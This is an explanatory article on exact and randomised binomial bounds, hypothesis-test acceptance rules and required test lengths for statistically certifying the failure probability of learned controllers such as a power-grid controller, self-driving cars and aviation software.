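The usual two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, as given in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), assigns half of δ to a lower limit. For the utility's 3 unsafe days, this raises the upper limit from 0.77% to 0.87%, the exact one-sided bound for δ = 2.5%.

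The utility doesn't need the lower limit, and allocating half of δ to it can change the utility's decision. With 4 unsafe days, the controller passes under the one-sided bound of 0.91% but fails under the two-sided interval, whose upper end is 1.02%.

The theorem does not extend to two-sided intervals, because another interval can be tighter at one end and looser at the other. If only the total error matters, other non-randomised intervals are also candidates. Kabaila (2013) mentions one, proposed by Blaker in 2000, in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*.

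### Adding a random number to the count

In 1950, W. L. Stevens found a way to remove the exact bound's excess coverage. The tester draws a random number V, uniform between 0 and 1, and adds it to the count. The randomised upper bound is the solution of

P(K < k; p) + V · P(K = k; p) = δ.

This is the equation for the exact bound U(k) when V is 1, and for U(k − 1), the exact bound with one fewer failure, when V is 0. The randomised bound is therefore never above the exact bound. For the utility's 3 unsafe days, it lies between 0.63% and 0.77%, and V = 0.5 gives 0.71%.

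The bound's coverage is exactly 1 − δ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The left side of the equation is the probability that a new test would give a total K + V no larger than the one observed. Because K + V has a continuous distribution, this probability is itself uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The bound misses the true p when this probability falls below δ, which happens exactly a fraction δ of the time.

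The randomised bound is also "uniformly most accurate", which means that if the true failure probability is p, then for every q above p it has the smallest chance of any valid bound of being q or higher. Voráček (2024) proves this for the binomial case in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. The result does not require the bounds to be monotone. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound is the shortest non-randomised bound only among those that are monotone, although Voráček describes it as the shortest without stating this condition.

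Voráček's application is image classification. A program checks whether small changes to a picture could alter its label by classifying many noisy copies and computing a lower bound on how often the label stays the same. With 100 copies and 99.9% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound can't exceed 93%, even if all 100 labels agree. The randomised bound can be higher, so the program can certify some pictures against larger changes.

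### Testing the randomised bound on robots

Robotics researchers often test a controller fewer than 50 times, because every run takes time on a real machine. Randomisation helps most with such small samples. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, applied the randomised bound to robots that had learned tasks by imitating human demonstrations. They computed a lower bound on the probability of success, which is equivalent, as Thulin points out, because one minus that bound is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

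To measure tightness, they use the expected shortage, which is the average amount by which the lower bound falls short of the true success probability s. If a particular bound L is above s, its shortage counts as zero. The expected shortage can also be written as an integral:

expected shortage = ∫ P(L ≤ q) dq, for q from 0 to s.

The integral adds up, over every value q that is too low, the probability that the bound fails to rule out q. A uniformly most accurate bound minimises each of these probabilities, so it also minimises the integral.

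Since s is unknown, Vincent and colleagues report the largest expected shortage over all possible values of s. This worst case depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level, so a researcher can use it to plan a test. It is hard to find because the expected shortage can have several peaks. Vincent and colleagues split s into two variables, so that the expected shortage rises with one and falls with the other. The values at the corners of any region then bound the expected shortage inside it, so a computer can search region by region without missing the maximum.

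A test of the bound used five simulated manipulation tasks with colours changed in each scene, such as a can made lime green. For each task, 1,000 runs gave an estimate of the true success rate. This was followed by 100 separate 95% bounds, each computed from 40 runs.

| Task | Bounds that held, out of 100 | Average shortage | Shortage predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 97 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
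| Lift | 94 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| Square | 90 | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| Tool hang | 97 | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| Transport | 96 | 0.105 | 0.115 |

The result for the square task looks low but is compatible with 95% coverage. If the true coverage is 95%, 90 or fewer bounds in a set of 100 will hold about 3% of the time, and this will happen in at least one of five sets about 13% of the time.

They then tested a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when no other red object was in view, which gave a randomised lower bound of 64.1% on its success probability. When a second red object was on the table, it succeeded in 4 of 50 runs, and the bound was 3.5%. The worst-case expected shortage for 50 runs was 11.8 percentage points.

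The ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds for these results are 64.0% and 2.8%, so randomisation gained little here. A luckier draw could have raised the bounds to as much as 66.2% and 4.0% with the same robot runs. A user who required a 60% success rate would have made the same decision in every case.

### Identical evidence, opposite verdicts

The random draw matters more when a result is close to the limit. Suppose a controller completes 200 simulated days with no unsafe outcome, and the utility again uses ε = 1% and δ = 5%. The exact bound is 1.49%, so the controller fails. With no unsafe days, the equation for the randomised bound becomes V(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05. The bound is below 1% if V is less than 0.05/0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.37, so the controller passes 37% of the time under the randomised rule. Two utilities with identical controllers and test records could reach opposite verdicts because one drew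 0.2 and the other drew 0.6.

The rule does meet its 5% limit overall. If the true p is 1%, the chance of 200 safe days is 13.4%, and the rule approves the controller in 37% of those cases, which gives 5%. But anyone who reads the certificate can also learn V. If V is below 0.37, the chance of approving a controller with a p just above 1% is 13.4%; otherwise it is zero. The 5% is an average over these two situations, and the utility is always in one of them. Kabaila makes a general version of this argument. Because the distribution of V does not depend on p, many statisticians would treat V as fixed when drawing conclusions, which leads back to the non-randomised bound.

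If V is below 0.05 after a perfect record, the equation has no solution and the bound is 0%, which would mean that the controller never fails. This happens for one in twenty perfect records, even when the record is a single safe run.

With randomisation, a vendor could also cheat by secretly redrawing V. Redrawing it up to five times would give the vendor a 90% chance of passing with the same 200 runs. Kabaila considers a remedy in which a reputable organisation issues each random number online and keeps a permanent public record of it. This would make redrawing harder to hide, but identical evidence could still lead to opposite verdicts.

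Korn proposed in 1987 to take the random number from the data instead. If 3 of 1,000 days were unsafe, there are about 166 million equally likely ways to order the safe and unsafe days. Korn ranks these arrangements and converts the rank of the observed one into a number between 0 and 1, so two analysts with the same data always get the same bound. However, the bound then depends on the order of the days, which carries no information about p if the days are independent. Kabaila reports Senn's objection that the ranking is arbitrary and many others would work equally well. If all 200 days in a record are safe, there is only one possible arrangement, and Korn's bound equals the exact one.

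Randomised bounds make sense for comparing methods over many experiments, where the effect of the random draws averages out. They are poorly suited to a certificate, because each controller gets one verdict and the vendor can reasonably ask for the reason behind it. Simulated runs usually take little enough computing time that a tester who wants a tighter bound can run more of them.

### Conformal prediction and the binomial bound

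Coppola and Mazo criticise the use of training-conditional conformal prediction in safety certification. Vladimir Vovk introduced the method in 2012. It can be applied to runs that are either safe or unsafe.

1. Before the test, the tester fixes a threshold J and an error level δ.
2. The tester runs n scenarios. If at most J are unsafe, the method predicts that the next run will be "safe". Otherwise it predicts "safe or unsafe".
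3. The tester solves P(K ≤ J; E) = δ for E. Vovk's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test will produce a prediction whose chance of being wrong is at most E.

The guarantee concerns the prediction rather than p. Coppola and Mazo illustrate the difference with two runs and J = 1. Take E = 90%, which corresponds to a confidence of 81%, and suppose the true p is 95%. If one run is safe and the other unsafe, the method predicts "safe". Anyone who concludes from a "safe" prediction, with 81% confidence, that p is at most 90% is wrong every time, because p is 95%. The theorem still holds because both runs are unsafe 90.25% of the time, and the method then predicts "safe or unsafe", which can't be wrong.

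A binomial bound instead gives an upper limit on p for every possible count of unsafe runs. With the same two runs and the same confidence, the exact bound is 56% after no unsafe runs, 90% after one and 100% after two. The 90% bound is just as wrong when p is 95%. But the guarantee is about how often the bound given by this method is at least p over repeated tests, which is what a certifier needs to know.

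In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) set out to certify a set of starting states from which a neural-network controller would keep three simulated cars from colliding. They counted the unsafe runs and used that count to solve for the failure probability. Coppola and Mazo, who criticise this paper among others, object that Vovk's theorem requires the tester to fix J and E before seeing the data.

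The objection is correct, but it affects the proof more than the value of the bound. Replacing J with the observed count k gives the equation P(K ≤ k; E) = δ, whose solution is the exact upper bound. The coverage proof for that bound already allows for a random k. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) claimed in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that their conformal result reduces to the Clopper-Pearson bound when outcomes are binary. Coppola and Mazo reject this because a guarantee about prediction sets is not a guarantee about p. For a fixed controller, a fixed set of starting states and independent runs, a certifier can keep the same value and justify it with the binomial argument.

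## The accept or reject rule and its limit on false certification

The utility accepts the controller because the upper bound of 0.77% is below its 1% limit. The general rule is to accept a controller if and only if the exact upper bound U(k) is at most the tolerance ε. Accepting a controller whose true p is above ε is a false certification, and the rule keeps the probability of that at or below δ.

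### The rule as a limit on the number of unsafe days

The utility can calculate before the test how many unsafe days it will allow. This critical count, c, is the largest k for which P(K ≤ k; ε) ≤ δ. Accepting when k ≤ c is equivalent to accepting when U(k) ≤ ε.

1. P(K ≤ k; p) falls as p rises, and it equals δ at p = U(k). If U(k) is at or below ε, the probability at ε is therefore at most δ. If U(k) is above ε, the probability at ε is above δ. (If every run is unsafe, the bound and the probability are both 1, so the controller fails either way.)
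2. P(K ≤ k; ε) grows with k. If one count is low enough to pass, every smaller count is too, so the passing counts are exactly 0, 1, …, c.

For the grid, with n = 1,000, ε = 1% and δ = 5%:

| Unsafe days k | P(K ≤ k) if p = 1% | Exact upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.77% | Accept |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.91% | Accept |
| 5 | 6.6% | 1.05% | Reject |
| 6 | 12.9% | 1.18% | Reject |

The critical count is 4, so a contract with the vendor can set the passing limit at 4 unsafe days in 1,000, and nobody has to compute a bound afterwards. If the test is so short that even a record with no unsafe days has a probability above δ at p = ε, there is no critical count and no controller can pass.

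### Why an unsafe controller rarely passes

Suppose the true p is above ε. The controller passes only if K ≤ c, and the probability of that falls as p rises, so

P(K ≤ c; p) < P(K ≤ c; ε) ≤ δ.

This proves the limit on false certification for every unsafe controller and every n. It also shows that the worst case is a controller with p just above 1%, since the chance of a false certificate approaches 2.9% as p falls to 1%. The chance is 0.08% at p = 1.5% and about one in 67,000 at p = 2%.

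The limit also follows from the coverage of the upper bound U(k). If the utility accepts a controller with p above ε, then U(k) ≤ ε < p. The bound is then below p, which happens with probability at most δ. *SafeRestore* (2026) uses this argument for a system that restores degraded microscope images for factory inspection. The system must pass two tests, one for losing evidence of defects and one for spurious detections, and the paper splits a total error level of 10% equally between them.

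That split is stricter than necessary. A controller that breaks one of the limits passes that limit's test at most 5% of the time, so it passes both tests at most 5% of the time. A utility with separate limits for overloads and blackouts could therefore use the full δ in each test, as long as the controller has to pass both. It needs to split δ only if it wants to publish both bounds and claim that they hold simultaneously.

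### Why the actual error is 2.9% and not 5%

The utility allowed a 5% chance of false certification, but under its test the chance is at most 2.9%. As with the bound's extra coverage, this is because unsafe days come in whole numbers. Allowing 4 unsafe days gives a worst case of 2.9%, and allowing 5 would raise it to 6.6%, which is over the limit.

The unused part of the 5% depends on n. The critical count is 4 for any n from 913 to 1,048, and over that range the worst-case error falls from almost 5% to 2.1%. The gaps between achievable error levels are much wider in tiny tests. In a two-trial example from *Most Powerful Tests, Size of Union-Intersection and Intersection-Union Tests, p-Values* (2020), the only levels between 0 and 100% are 25% and 75%.

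The test's false certification rate is below the allowed 5%. This makes it safer for the public, but it also rejects some good controllers that a test with a rate of exactly 5% could have passed.

### The burden of proof

The rule is a hypothesis test. Its default assumption, called the null hypothesis, is that the controller is unsafe, with p at or above ε. The test rejects this assumption, and the controller passes, only if an unsafe controller would be unlikely to produce a record at least as good.

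Suppose the utility instead presumed the controller safe and rejected it only on strong evidence of danger. At the same 5% level, it would reject the controller only if 16 or more of the 1,000 days were unsafe. A controller with 15 unsafe days would pass, although its observed failure rate is one and a half times the limit.

This version of the test also gives vendors a reason to test less. With only 10 simulated days, one unsafe day is not strong evidence that p exceeds 1%, so the controller would still pass. A controller that fails on 10% of days would pass this test 74% of the time. With no simulated days, any controller would pass. When the null is "unsafe", a short test makes it harder for the vendor to pass. No controller can pass a 1% limit at δ = 5% with fewer than 299 runs, and *SafeRestore* sets the bound to 100% when there are no observations.

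Regulators have the same choice when they decide whether to release land that once held radioactive material. *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes both versions. In Scenario A the null hypothesis is that the site exceeds the release criteria, so weak evidence means the site fails. In Scenario B the null hypothesis is that the site meets them, so weak evidence means it passes. The significance level, which the analyst sets directly, limits wrongful releases in Scenario A but wrongful refusals in Scenario B. To limit wrongful releases in Scenario B, the analyst has to take enough measurements. In Scenario A, many sites slightly below the criteria will fail unless the survey is large.

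The choice of null hypothesis alone can decide the outcome. Cole and McBride (2004), in *Assessing impacts of dredge spoil disposal using equivalence tests*, studied reefs off New Plymouth, New Zealand, after a trial dumping of 47,000 cubic metres of sand. They compared six sites in the sand's predicted path with six distant ones, and treated a difference of up to half a standard deviation as harmless. They could reject neither the hypothesis that the effect was harmless nor the hypothesis that it was harmful. Given the same counts of shellfish and seaweed, a regulator who presumed safety would have approved the dumping, and one who demanded proof of safety would have refused. Cole and McBride calculated that even if the sand had no effect, a study would need about 80 sites in each group to have an 87% chance of showing that it was harmless.

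### Why the observed rate is not enough

A simpler rule would accept a controller if the observed rate k/n is at most ε. For the grid, this allows up to 10 unsafe days. The table shows how often each rule accepts a controller, depending on its true p.

| True p | Exact bound at most 1% (k ≤ 4) | Observed rate at most 1% (k ≤ 10) | Presumed safe (k ≤ 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
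| 1.0% | 2.9% | 58% | 95% |
| 1.5% | 0.08% | 12% | 57% |
| 2.0% | 0.0015% | 1.0% | 15% |

Under the observed-rate rule, a controller just above the limit is more likely to pass than to fail. If nε is a whole number, it is the median of the count for a controller with p = ε, so such a controller has at least a 50% chance of passing however many days are run. The utility would in effect be choosing a δ of 50% or more. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same fact about medians to prove that the exact upper bound is never below the observed rate when δ is at most 50%, so the exact rule is never more lenient than the observed-rate rule at any sensible error level.

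Small samples also increase the risk of false certification. A single safe day gives an observed failure rate of zero, so a controller that fails on half of all days would have a 50% chance of passing a one-day test.

In one test by GS and colleagues, a controller for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes against a limit of 5%, but was rejected because the upper bound on its failure probability was 5.1%. The bound was this far above the observed rate partly because they were certifying each controller under nine noise settings at once and divided their 10% error level by nine. For a single test at 10%, the exact bound would have been 4.9% and the controller would have passed, so a verdict this close depends on the choice of δ.

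### Whether another rule could pass more safe controllers

The exact rule often rejects good controllers. One with p = 0.5%, half the limit, is rejected more often than accepted. But no other test on the same data can accept them more often without a higher worst-case probability of false certification.

Take any p₁ below ε, and compare how probable a count k is under p₁ and under ε. The ratio is

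(p₁/ε)ᵏ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − ε))ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which falls as k rises. Low counts are therefore the best evidence for p₁ over ε. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the basic theorem on optimal tests, the best test accepts counts in order of this ratio, from the highest down, until it has used up its permitted error. The order is the same for every p₁ below ε. So among all tests with a worst-case error of at most 2.9%, accepting when k ≤ 4 gives every controller with p below 1% its best chance of passing. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, notes that one exists for this pair of hypotheses.

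However, the utility allowed an error level of 5%, and at that level the most powerful test requires a random draw. *Lecture 20*, from an MIT statistics course, explains that with discrete data the tester may have to break ties at random to use the full error level. The utility would still accept a controller with 0 to 4 unsafe days, and would accept one with exactly 5 with probability 57%. That would raise the pass rate for a controller with p = 0.5% from 44% to 54%. But the objection to the randomised bound applies here too.

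Accepting a controller when k ≤ 4 is the best non-randomised rule at the 5% level only among rules that, like the bounds, never treat a controller worse for having fewer unsafe days. A rule that accepted 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 unsafe days but rejected 4 would have a worst-case error of 4.8%, and it would pass a controller with p = 0.9% in 8.1% of tests, compared with 5.4% under k ≤ 4.

### What a rejection means

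If 5 of the 1,000 days are unsafe, the observed rate is 0.5% and the bound is 1.05%, so the utility rejects the controller. This result shows only that the evidence was too weak to rule out a p above 1%, so the utility should not announce that the controller is unsafe. Doing so would treat a failure to disprove a claim as evidence for it, which *Statistical significance and its critics* points out is a well-known fallacy.

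To show that the controller exceeds the limit, the utility needs the opposite test, which requires at least 16 unsafe days. If it runs both tests on the same count, it certifies the controller at 4 or fewer unsafe days, concludes that the controller exceeds the limit at 16 or more, and reaches no conclusion from 5 to 15. Each of the two firm conclusions is wrong less than 5% of the time, even in its own worst case. After an inconclusive result the vendor may only need a longer test, but a controller shown to exceed the limit needs retraining.

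Some certification schemes formally include this third verdict. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) certify learned controllers for industrial plants with the verdicts "deploy", "no-deploy" and "abstain". If the scheme abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. They reason that deploying an unsafe controller can cause safety violations, while abstaining only means accepting the fallback's lower performance. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers they deployed were unsafe, compared with 16.4% when they removed the option to abstain.

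Abstaining is only as safe as the fallback, though. The fallback in *DEPLOY-RL* is a version of robust model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the plant and leaves a margin for error. The standard version of that method had an unsafe rate of 11.2% in the same comparison. The fallback has tighter constraints, but a utility would still want to test it.

The guarantee in *DEPLOY-RL* is also weaker than the binomial one. It comes from conformal prediction and limits the probability that a controller drawn from a pool is both unsafe and deployed. Jang and colleagues set that limit at 10%, so a scheme that deployed every controller would meet it if only 5% of the pool were unsafe. The binomial rule limits each unsafe controller's probability of passing, no matter how rarely its vendor produces unsafe controllers.

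### Who sets the limits

The mathematics works for any ε and δ, so someone has to choose them. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that AI regulation omits this step. The EU AI Act, the US risk management framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for high-risk systems to be safe, but according to Levy and Perl, none of them states an acceptable failure probability or a technical method for checking whether a system meets it.

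Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first fix the acceptable failure probability ε and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer then tests the system and computes an upper bound on its failure rate, and the system receives its certificate if and only if the bound is at most ε. The authority has to choose ε because engineering cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. They compare ε to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility. Publishing ε beforehand also lets anyone with access to the system check the certificate by repeating the test against the same number.

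This division of labour seems right and fits the binomial rule better than the statistical tools Levy and Perl recommend. One of these tools, RoMA, measures how confident a neural network is in its best wrong answer when the input changes slightly, fits a normal distribution to those scores, and estimates the failure probability from its tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold if the scores are not normal, which often happens with language models. The binomial rule counts unsafe runs, so it does not need to assume normality.

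They also acknowledge that the second tool, gRoMA, relies on Hoeffding's inequality and may force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. In their example, the camera system behind a car's emergency brakes, they borrow a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours from aviation. At 99% confidence, a developer would need to sample about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images just to shrink Hoeffding's margin to one in a billion. The exact bound would still need 4.6 billion images without a failure. The hourly limit would also need converting, because the test measures failures per altered image. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work.

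A more basic gap is that their authority fixes the operating conditions and the failure-rate limit ε, but not δ, the remaining chance of error. They say that regulators and the law must accommodate this chance, but not who decides how large it may be. If the developer could decide, ε would mean little, so the authority should set both numbers. For example, with ε = 1%, a vendor with 8 unsafe days in 1,000 fails at δ = 5% but passes at δ = 35%, and could truthfully say that an upper bound on its failure rate was below 1%.

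The EPA guidance suggests choosing δ by considering the chance of error over the whole range of possible contamination, as well as at the limit itself. In radiation protection, the usual model is that 10% more dose means 10% more risk, so releasing a site slightly over the limit does slightly more harm than releasing one just under it. EPA accepts that a fairly high error rate at the limit may then be adequate, provided it is lower for worse sites. Where harm jumps at a threshold, the error rate at the limit should be low. For the grid, δ = 5% is easier to defend because a controller with p = 1.1% causes about four unsafe days a year, hardly more than the utility has agreed to tolerate, and the chance of approving a much worse one is tiny.

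*Right-to-Act* (2026) raises a different issue in response to Levy and Perl. A certificate covers a system's behaviour over a distribution of situations, but it does not settle whether the system should carry out a particular decision. A certified grid controller could still decide to disconnect the wrong line. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that switches to a fallback when conditions leave the certified range, but it would not stop a bad decision made within that range.

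## How many scenarios a certificate needs

Even a perfect controller needs 299 simulated days to be certified under the utility's 1% limit, and a test that short rejects many controllers whose failure rates are well below 1%. A lower limit needs more runs, and certifying the failure rates required in aviation would take a very large number.

### The shortest possible test

The shortest test allows no unsafe runs. As in the zero-failure bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ must then be at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

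n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the right side is 2.9957/0.01005 = 298.07, so the minimum is 299.

| Tolerance ε | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 13.8 billion |

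The number of runs needed depends much more strongly on the tolerance ε than on the confidence level 1 − δ. Cutting ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs, while cutting δ from 5% to one in a million, a factor of 50,000, takes less than five times as many.

### Allowing some unsafe runs

To allow c unsafe runs, the utility needs the smallest n for which P(K ≤ c; ε) ≤ δ. With c = 1 and the utility's limits, the condition is

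0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The left side is 5.02% at n = 472 and 4.98% at n = 473, so the certificate needs 473 scenarios. Each further unsafe run adds a term to the sum, and a computer increases n until the sum is at most 5%.

The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial when failures are rare, so it gives a good starting guess for the number of runs needed. Let m be the Poisson mean for which the probability of c or fewer failures is 5%. Then m/ε is slightly above the exact number of runs.

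| Unsafe runs allowed (c) | m | m/ε | Smallest n | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 299.6 | 299 | |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474.4 | 473 | 174 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 629.6 | 628 | 155 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 775.4 | 773 | 145 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 915.4 | 913 | 140 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1,051.3 | 1,049 | 136 |

As tests get longer, the number of runs that must be added for each extra unsafe run allowed falls towards 1/ε, or 100. A longer test can therefore pass with a higher observed failure rate. A test of 473 runs can pass with up to one failure (0.21%), a test of 1,049 with up to five (0.48%), and a test of 10,000 with up to 83 (0.83%).

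The utility has to pick one row before it starts, because carrying on to 473 runs after a failure in the first 299 would raise the error rate.

### Rejecting a safe controller

Rejecting a controller whose p is below ε is the opposite error to false certification, and a valid test can make this error most of the time. The table gives the chance of passing each of two tests that meet the utility's 5% limit on false certification.

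| True p | 299 runs, none unsafe | 1,000 runs, at most 4 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1.0% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

The longer test is better both at passing controllers well within the official limit and at rejecting those that exceed it. To have a 90% chance of passing the 299-run test, a vendor needs a controller with p of about 0.035%, or 1/28 of the limit. For the 1,000-run test, 0.24% is enough. Running fewer simulations therefore holds vendors to a much stricter standard than the utility announced, without making the certificate more trustworthy.

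### Choosing n and c from both errors

To control both errors, the utility names a failure probability p₁, below ε, at which a controller ought to pass, and the largest chance β of rejecting such a controller that it will accept. It then works upwards from c = 0. For each c, it finds the smallest n that meets the limit on false certification, and checks whether P(K ≤ c; p₁) is at least 1 − β. The first c that passes the check gives the shortest suitable test. For ε = 1%, δ = 5% and β = 10%, the results are:

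| p₁ | n | c | Chance of passing at p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 | 1 | 92% |
| 0.3% | 1,049 | 5 | 90.1% |
| 0.5% | 2,546 | 17 | 90.5% |

For p₁ = 0.7%, the utility would need about 8,000 runs. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the two rates the test must distinguish get closer together. The utility's 1,000-run test is about the right length if it expects vendors to offer controllers with p around 0.3%, but much too short if they can only manage 0.5%.

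The method comes from industrial acceptance sampling, which engineers at Bell Laboratories developed in the 1920s. A factory inspects a sample from each batch of parts and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than c defects. In that field, δ is the consumer's risk and β is the producer's risk. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply the same two risks to tests that run until a set number of failures has occurred. They hold the producer's risk at 5% and consider a system that fails ten times as often as it should. A test that ends at the first failure accepts this system more than half the time, while a test that ends at the third accepts it about 1% of the time.

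### When failures must be extremely rare

Butler and Finelli, writing about software for aircraft and nuclear reactors, consider a system that has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system is this reliable, through a test with no failures, takes three times as long.

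Such requirements have a sensible origin, even though they sound absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the figure of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

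Other kinds of evidence do not make up for too few scenarios. A development method's perfect record gives only limited assurance about the next project. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no prior opinion who has seen n successes in n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure after ten successes. Running several separately written programs and letting them vote can turn three modest failure rates into a tiny one, but only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Learned controllers trained in the same simulator could easily share weaknesses too.

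According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the most demanding safety level, but another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Self-driving cars are the best-known case. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) treats each mile as a trial and uses the formula for a test with no failures. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, so the distance is now achievable. But miles driven over several years count towards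 a single certificate only if the software stayed the same throughout.

A clean record is also the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars are truly 20% safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of proving any improvement at 95% confidence, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. If the cars are 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

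*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the 5 billion figure and similar estimates use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is right in principle, since Kalra and Paddock use a version of the Wald bound here. But correcting the error doesn't make road testing more feasible, because an exact Poisson calculation raises the 11 billion miles to about 13 billion. The 275 million figure is unaffected because it uses the binomial formula.

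### What fast simulation changes

A simulator can run faster than real time and on many processors at once. If one simulated day takes a second, the utility can simulate 299 days in five minutes. The 3 billion days needed for a one-in-a-billion tolerance would take 95 years on one processor and five weeks on 1,000.

Butler and Finelli anticipated this with an example in which a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Demonstrating their one-in-a-billion requirement then takes about 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. They thought such a speedup was of little use, because a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second and checking whether each output is correct often takes longer than producing it. Both problems are smaller for the utility, because its controller acts every few minutes and its simulator checks each day's results automatically.

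Speed does not reduce n, though, or make the simulator more accurate, and accuracy matters more as ε shrinks. Suppose the controller always fails under a combination of faults that the simulator's designers never thought of, and this combination occurs on one day in ten million. The real failure probability is then at least a hundred times the one-in-a-billion tolerance, but 3 billion simulated days without a failure would not reveal it.

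### Sampling the dangerous scenarios more often

Most simulated days are uneventful, so it is tempting to simulate mainly the dangerous ones. Importance sampling does this and then corrects for it. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution g that favours trouble, instead of the stated distribution f, and gives each run the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x). The estimate of p is the average of w(x)U(x), where U(x) is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. It is correct on average because g cancels:

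∫ (f(x)/g(x)) U(x) g(x) dx = ∫ f(x) U(x) dx = p.

The controller that fails on 5% of stormy days and 0.1% of calm ones has p = 0.59% when a tenth of days are stormy. If the utility makes half of its 1,000 simulated days stormy, it expects about 25 unsafe days instead of 6. Each stormy day then has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each calm day has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

The estimate now depends on which days are unsafe as well as how many. If all 25 unsafe days are stormy, the estimate is 25 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.5%. If 20 are stormy and 5 are calm, it is 1.3%. The binomial formula assumes that every unsafe run counts equally, so the exact bound does not apply to the weighted total. With only two kinds of day, the utility could compute an exact bound for each and combine them, but in most applications the weights vary from scenario to scenario.

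A badly chosen g can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the utility makes 99% of the days stormy. Calm days then have a weight of 90, and only about ten appear in the test. In 99% of tests none of these is unsafe, so the test misses calm-day failures. In the remaining 1%, a single unsafe calm day adds nine percentage points to the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare language-model outputs, calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even as the test produces more failures.

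### The bound that replaces the exact one

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step method for obtaining a valid upper bound from weighted runs.

1. Search for failures. A statistical model of the controller's behaviour, called a Gaussian process, picks each new scenario near the suspected border between safe and unsafe, and the results outline a failure-prone region.
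2. Fix a mixed sampling distribution. A share α of the new runs comes from the failure-prone region and the rest from the stated distribution f. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), even if the search missed some failures.
3. Draw N fresh, independent scenarios from the mixture and compute an upper bound on p.

The bound uses the average Z̄ of the weighted outcomes and their sample variance V:

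upper bound = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)).

This is an empirical Bernstein bound. Like the exact bound, it has coverage of at least 1 − δ for every N. Unlike the exact bound, it can't be said to be the tightest, and the tester must know the densities of both distributions to compute the weights. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that a larger α makes the search for failures more aggressive, while a smaller one protects against errors in the model that guides the search. A researcher at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, worked on the method.

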